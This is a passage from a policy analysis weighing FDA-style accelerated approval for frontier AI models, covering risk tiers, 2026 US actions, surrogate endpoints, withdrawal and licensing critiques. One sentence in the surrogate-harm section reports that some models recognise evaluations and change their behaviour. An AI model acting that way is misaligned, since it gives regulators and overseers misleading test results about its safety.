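| No severe risks | No extra restrictions under frontier AI regulation | Chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions |
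| No severe risks found, but notable uncertainty | Limits on transferring the weights to high-risk parties; careful monitoring for a period such as 12 months | Assistant that can synthesise scientific literature as well as a human, but not produce new insights |
| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | Safeguards such as identity checks, banned applications, or restriction to beneficial applications | Assistant that helps to develop vaccines, but could also predict pathogens that evade them |
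| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | No deployment | Assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture |

The second level is probably the closest any of these proposals comes to accelerated approval. People could use the model while its risks were still uncertain, and the regulator would reassess them later. But the burden of proof is nearly the reverse of the FDA's. A drug company has to produce positive evidence from a confirmatory trial, whereas a model could move up to "no severe risk" if no clear evidence of severe risk appeared during the monitoring period. A year without such evidence might mean that the model is safe or that nobody looked hard enough.

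The paper partly addresses this by recommending that developers repeat a lighter risk assessment regularly, for example every three months, and keep the ability to withdraw a model at short notice. These precautions are sensible, but neither is a specified test with a deadline. A model also enters the second level because its assessment was inconclusive, not because it shows promise of a benefit.

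Benefits matter more at the third level. The vaccine assistant could be extremely valuable, and the rules would let researchers use it without giving everyone access to its dangerous capabilities. Restricting who can use such a model, and for what, seems more promising than reviewing it faster, since the reviewers already know it is dangerous. How well this works depends on the safeguards, which the authors say developers should test rigorously.

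Anderljung and colleagues also cite the special certificates that let companies fly experimental aircraft under restrictions. They use this example to argue for oversight during development, but it could equally be a precedent for limited early access. Deployment permits under the 2024 CAIP bill would cover a specific set of users, and Mowshowitz suggests that a narrow permit, such as one for research, could have looser standards than one for general release. Salvador's deployment cards could carry similar conditions. To turn any of these into accelerated approval, a regulator would have to add a follow-up test and a rule for withdrawing permission.

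### US practice in 2026

The United States did not adopt a licensing regime in 2026, but the federal government affected when and how widely some frontier models became available. An executive order of June 2 disclaimed any mandatory licensing. On June 12, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which it later lifted. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview on June 26 and received clearance for broad release in July. A federal framework followed in August, but the government did not publish it.

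The GPT-5.6 release looked like a conditional release, with a small group of users getting access before the public, but the conditions were much less clear. A company with an accelerated approval knows which trial it must complete. Without a published framework, outsiders can't tell what evidence would move a model from preview to general release, or whether two developers with similar models would get the same decision.

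These events also show little sign of a preference for beneficial uses. Export controls and limited previews both restrict access because of risk. One possible exception is the "trusted partner" status that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) mentions in its work on Executive Order 14409, which tasks federal agencies with benchmarking AI models. Such a status could work as early access for a beneficial use if officials awarded it to, say, organisations that defend hospitals against cyberattacks, but it would be another judgement about risk if it depended only on an organisation's security and reliability.

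Legislators and advocacy groups have proposed more formal systems. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would provide for federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI. He introduced it on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* describes another bill, the Great American AI Act. Its "licensing regime" would license independent verification organisations, not models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would run the regime, evaluate AI systems and write voluntary standards. The draft's transparency duties apply to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so smaller companies are exempt regardless of what their models can do.

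*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the government intervene later than it would under licensing. The government would set standards, review developers and receive confidential reports on how far they have automated their own research. If serious threats still emerged, it could go to court to block or halt a system's development, internal use or release. A beneficial model would have less need of an expedited pathway because it would not be waiting for a licence. The drawback is that once the government found a problem, it would have to act quickly and persuade a court.

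### How the FDA treats medical AI

The FDA already runs expedited pathways for AI products, but only for medical devices with a stated use. An early example is IDx-DR, software that examines images of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. The FDA granted it breakthrough designation and authorised it in April 2018, after a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87% of the patients who had more than mild disease and about 90% of those who did not.

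The company behind IDx-DR made a specific claim about a specific group of patients, so the FDA could judge both how much the device might help and whether it worked. Even with the breakthrough designation, the company had to show that the device was accurate before selling it.

Generative AI is harder to fit into this system because it can give different answers to the same question and respond to requests outside its intended use. The FDA issued a discussion paper on the subject in August 2026 to collect views. The paper does not create a new pathway, so for now developers of generative AI devices have the same routes to market as other device companies.

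In December 2025, the FDA announced the TEMPO pilot for certain digital health devices used to manage chronic conditions. These can include AI products, and the pilot covers them when providers use them in ACCESS, a Medicare payment experiment. For the devices it selects, the FDA can choose not to enforce some of its requirements, including authorisation before sale, while the manufacturer collects and reports data on patient outcomes.

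The pilot is a form of conditional release and is closer to accelerated approval than any of the proposals for frontier models. Unlike a drug with accelerated approval, a device in the pilot doesn't need to have been approved. The FDA is only declining to enforce the rules for a limited group of products, whose makers can report on definite outcomes, such as whether patients' blood pressure has fallen.

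## Would accelerated approval work for general-purpose AI models?

Accelerated approval would probably work badly for a general-purpose AI model released for every use at once. It would have a better chance if the model were hosted (run on computers the developer controls) and approved for a stated use. A regulator could then measure results for that use and make the developer cut off access if the results were poor. Someone would still have to find an early measure that predicts the model's benefits, and a good test result would provide little evidence about the chance of a rare catastrophe.

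### The conditions for approval regulation

Accelerated approval is a form of approval regulation, so it depends on the same conditions. Carpenter and Ezell describe what makes the FDA's regime workable and ask whether frontier AI is similar:

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Definable product | An identifiable molecule | A model that others can alter through further training or by connecting it to other software |
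| Identifiable firms | A known sponsor for each drug | Well-known developers for now, but many other companies that adapt and deploy their models |
| Measurable risks | Familiar harms, such as liver damage, and large samples | Possible harms with no precedent and no reliable probabilities |
| Observable testing and development | Registered trials that involve hospitals and outside scientists | Mostly internal tests and patchy disclosure, though computing providers may notice large training runs |
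| Enforceable rules | Doctors and insurers who help to keep unapproved drugs out of use | Developers who might hide their work or move abroad, and thieves who might steal a model's weights |

Carpenter and Ezell find the fit weak, mainly because the rules would be hard to enforce and there are no established indicators of catastrophic risk. AI evaluators often rely on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, but testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

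However, Carpenter and Ezell say that none of this makes licensing impossible. US drug regulation took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let the government remove drugs from the market but not block them beforehand. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove effectiveness followed in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell mention that surrogate endpoints grew out of the FDA's experience, but they don't propose an expedited pathway for AI.

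When the FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, it had thirty years of evidence on whether drugs worked, which gave it some basis for deciding which shortcuts to trust. An AI regulator that began with accelerated approval would have no such record. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that gradual learning is dangerous if the most severe harms come early, because it may be hard to recover from them.

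### Could a test stand in for real benefits?

A surrogate endpoint stands in for a direct measure of efficacy. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which grew out of a workshop with experts on drugs and AI, describes a lack of consensus on what counts as efficacy in AI, so it is unclear what a surrogate endpoint for AI should predict. A drug company and the FDA agree on an endpoint for a particular disease, but the maker of a general-purpose model is much less likely to make a claim specific enough to test.

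Software development is probably the easiest place to look for a surrogate, because programmers leave detailed records of their work. For *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang used records from more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared how their output changed. One measure was the number of commits, which are small bundles of related code changes. Commits look like a good surrogate because they appear quickly, are easy to count and are a step towards finished software.

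Developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases. The researchers also found that the number of new apps had generally risen in four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. They attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks, because AI can write code quickly but people still have to review it and decide what to ship.

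Commits and releases both rose, so commits might satisfy the FDA's "reasonably likely" test. But a regulator who weighs benefits against risks also needs to know roughly how large they are, and the rise in commits was six times the rise in releases. The relationship also changed between generations of tools. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%. A regulator who assumed the same ratio for the later tools would have predicted a 50% rise in releases instead of 30%.

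The study may understate the benefits because it doesn't measure software quality directly and leaves out programs that companies build for internal use. Still, if a surrogate is so loosely related to benefits in a field with such good records, surrogates will probably be worse in law or teaching.

A surrogate can also be valid for some people and not others. *SurroPilot* (2026), which presents a tool for evaluating surrogate endpoints, criticises existing methods for treating a surrogate as equally valid across a whole patient population. For a general-purpose model, the equivalent population is all of its users and all the tasks they give it.

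### Could a test stand in for harm?

Accelerated approval mainly relaxes the evidence required on a drug's benefit. With frontier models, regulators are mainly worried about harm, so a safety test would have to act as the surrogate for harm, which is even harder to predict than benefit.

Researchers normally validate a surrogate by checking it against outcomes in many past cases. They can do this for frequent harms, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, but not for an AI-assisted pandemic, which has no past cases. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) also reports that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Even a realistic test may therefore give a misleading result.

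Guha, Lawrence and colleagues point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that car crash tests are useful because they imitate common accidents. The developers of a general-purpose model may not know all of its uses when they create it, so they have no equivalent list of accidents to imitate.

### Who would run the confirmatory trial, and on what?

The developer could pay for the trial, as drug companies do, and an independent evaluator could run it. Choosing what to study is harder. No single trial could confirm that a general-purpose model is beneficial, so the regulator would have to approve the model for a specific use, as the FDA approves drugs for specific indications. For example, a developer might get early permission to offer a model to hospitals for finding weaknesses in their computer systems. The trial could then compare how quickly hospitals with and without the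 model fix serious flaws. The AI Now Institute also concludes that the FDA's approach suits specific applications better than the general-purpose models they are built on.

Approval by use would also require companies to share the work. The hospitals in this example would see the results but lack the developer's expertise and private information about the model. Carpenter and Ezell think this is a general problem with regulating the companies that deploy models.

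Running the trial after general release would be hard, as the evaluation group METR (2026) found. In August 2025 it began an experiment with 57 experienced software developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. For the same reason, 30% to 50% of participants said they had left some tasks off their lists, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group.

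METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people. But METR thinks the main cause was that developers now expected more from AI. The tasks they held back were probably those where AI would have helped most, so the experiment probably understated the benefit. Among developers who had taken part in METR's previous study, AI appeared to cut the time per task by 18%, but the confidence interval ran from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. METR called its data an unreliable measure of how much AI was helping.

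The FDA addresses the same problem by having the trial under way before approval, and this should work for AI too. The control group could keep using the previous model, which is a fair comparison because the regulator wants to know what the new one adds. A developer that releases a model in stages could also choose at random which applicants get access first, and compare them with those still waiting.

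Confirmatory trials would have to be quick. In Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an article against licensing, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson point out that AI models are often released and superseded within 10 to 15 months. If confirmation took three years, as it typically does for cancer drugs, the results would often arrive when hardly anyone still used the model.

Updates would complicate even a short trial. Guha and colleagues note that a regulator must decide when an update is big enough to need a new licence. The FDA has begun to let makers of AI medical devices describe certain changes in advance, so that the original approval covers them. A similar plan could let a trial continue through minor updates, though it would be less useful for a change that gave a model new abilities.

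### Can a regulator withdraw a model?

Withdrawing a hosted model is technically easy. Anthropic shut down Claude Fable during the 2026 dispute over export controls and restored it weeks later with new guardrails, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. By contrast, the FDA took years to withdraw Makena. A developer can also disable one capability or cut off one group of users and leave the rest of the service running.

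The regulator might not act quickly. The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA's power drops significantly once a product is on the market, and the same would probably happen with AI. Businesses build their own products on hosted models, so shutting down a model can disrupt companies around the world, and they would have good reason to lobby against it. An expiry date might help, because access would end automatically unless the developer produced the required results.

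Approval is much harder to withdraw for models with downloadable weights. Once people have copied the weights, a regulator can tell the developer to stop distributing them and can penalise companies that use them openly, but it can't delete the copies on private computers or in other countries. Permission to publish weights is therefore close to permanent, so it makes little sense to grant it provisionally, pending a later trial. A regulator could restrict accelerated approval to hosted models and require full evidence before a developer publishes weights.

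Hosting doesn't make every mistake reversible. Someone could steal the weights or use the model to plan an attack before the regulator withdraws it. Carpenter and Ezell note that a failed drug usually goes unused, with little risk that anyone will seize it for other purposes, whereas an unreleased model might still be worth stealing.

### Who bears the risk?

A patient who takes a drug with accelerated approval has a serious illness and usually few good alternatives. If the drug fails, most of the harm falls on the patient who chose to take it. This makes it easier to justify selling a drug before anyone has confirmed that it works.

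People often bear risks from AI that others chose to accept. The AI Now Institute distinguishes the "users" of a system, such as employers, banks and police forces, from its "subjects", the people they use it on. A job applicant may not know that software rejected them, and usually can't opt out. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, the victims might never have used AI.

The size and length of the risk matter too. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a product has a probability *p* of working. If it works, it produces a benefit *B* each month, and if it doesn't, it causes a harm *H* each month. Testing takes *T* months, and withdrawing a bad product takes a further *D* months. A regulator that waits for the test results gives up the benefits during testing but avoids the harm. Early release is better if:

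*pBT* > (1 − *p*)*H*(*T* + *D*)

The left side is the expected benefit from having the product during testing, and the right side is the expected harm from a bad product being on the market until the regulator removes it. Suppose *p* = 0.6, *B* = 10, *H* = 5, *T* = 24 and *D* = 12. The table shows the result for these values and how it changes when one assumption changes.

| Scenario | Expected benefit of early release | Expected harm | Better choice |
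|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 144 | 72 | Release |
| Withdrawal takes 60 months | 144 | 168 | Wait |
| Testing takes 6 months | 36 | 36 | Equal |
| A bad product also causes an unrecoverable loss of 200 | 144 | 152 | Wait |

With the original numbers, early release is better as long as withdrawal takes less than 48 months. But quick withdrawal doesn't help with an unrecoverable loss, such as mass deaths. Any such loss above 180 makes early release the worse choice, if testing would have revealed the danger. A catastrophic loss could be thousands of times larger than the monthly benefit, so even a small chance of it could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

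The six-month scenario matters because AI tests may well be much shorter than drug trials. Releasing a model early would then bring less benefit, but withdrawing it slowly would do just as much damage. The formula also adds up benefits and harms as if they fell on the same people. They mostly do for a drug, but for AI a regulator could approve an early release that suits users and developers but that the people at risk would reject.

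### The case against licensing

Some critics think governments should not license AI models at all, in which case there would be no approval process to accelerate. Thierer and Chilson focus mainly on the harm caused by delay. The FDA first approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. They cite estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. People blame officials when an approved drug does harm, but rarely for deaths that occur while a good drug awaits approval. Thierer and Chilson argue that holding back a frontier model could be even worse, because it could slow progress across the whole economy.

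Officials probably have this bias, and it is a good reason to have expedited pathways. But delay also saves lives when a product is dangerous. The FDA refused to approve thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that other countries had approved and that caused severe birth defects. The 10 to 15 years that Thierer and Chilson cite for developing a drug includes research and trials as well as the FDA's review. Delaying a new model by a few months would do much less harm, since people could keep using the previous one. Thierer and Chilson do accept that cybersecurity defenders could reasonably get early access to powerful tools, which is a limited kind of conditional release.

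Licensing could also protect large companies from competition. Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $985 million to bring a new drug to market, and worry that smaller AI developers could not afford a demanding licence. Thierer and Chilson's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (R Street Institute, 2023) adds that leading companies would help write the rules and would gain from raising their rivals' costs.

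A licence that applied only to the most expensive models would spare most small developers, and free advice from the regulator could help others, as it seems to have helped inexperienced drug companies. Developers who publish their weights would still be at a disadvantage if accelerated approval covered only hosted models. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may work better in an industry with few firms, because the regulator can keep track of them. A regulator might therefore find a concentrated industry convenient, which strengthens the worry about competition.

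The Cato Institute mainly objects to arbitrary standards. It says nobody knows what made the models that the government held back in 2026 too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. It expects officials with the power to hold models back to punish companies they dislike. But it concedes that an established process like the FDA's offers due process, some predictability and oversight by Congress, which it finds lacking in the White House's approach, and it wants Congress to set clear limits in law. Its argument therefore counts more against informal vetting than against a licence with published criteria.

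Published criteria would be hard to write. Thierer and Chilson argue that audits of AI are inherently subjective because people disagree about how to rank values such as privacy and accuracy. They would rather leave each use of AI to the agency that already knows the field. Their approach is persuasive for medical or financial products, but a health regulator is poorly placed to judge whether the underlying model could also help with a cyberattack. Guha and colleagues suggest "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test products under supervision before release, so that officials can learn what to measure before they begin licensing. Sandboxes would be especially useful for accelerated approval, which gives officials more discretion than ordinary approval because they must judge whether early evidence is good enough.

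Thierer and Chilson also think that requiring approval for tools that generate speech could violate the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect approval regulation to survive such a challenge. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably allow licensing with suitable procedural safeguards even if it affected speech. An agency would need new authority from Congress. Mark and Scher are more concerned that normal federal rulemaking could be too slow for AI. A regulator that relied on surrogate endpoints would have to revise them often as models changed.
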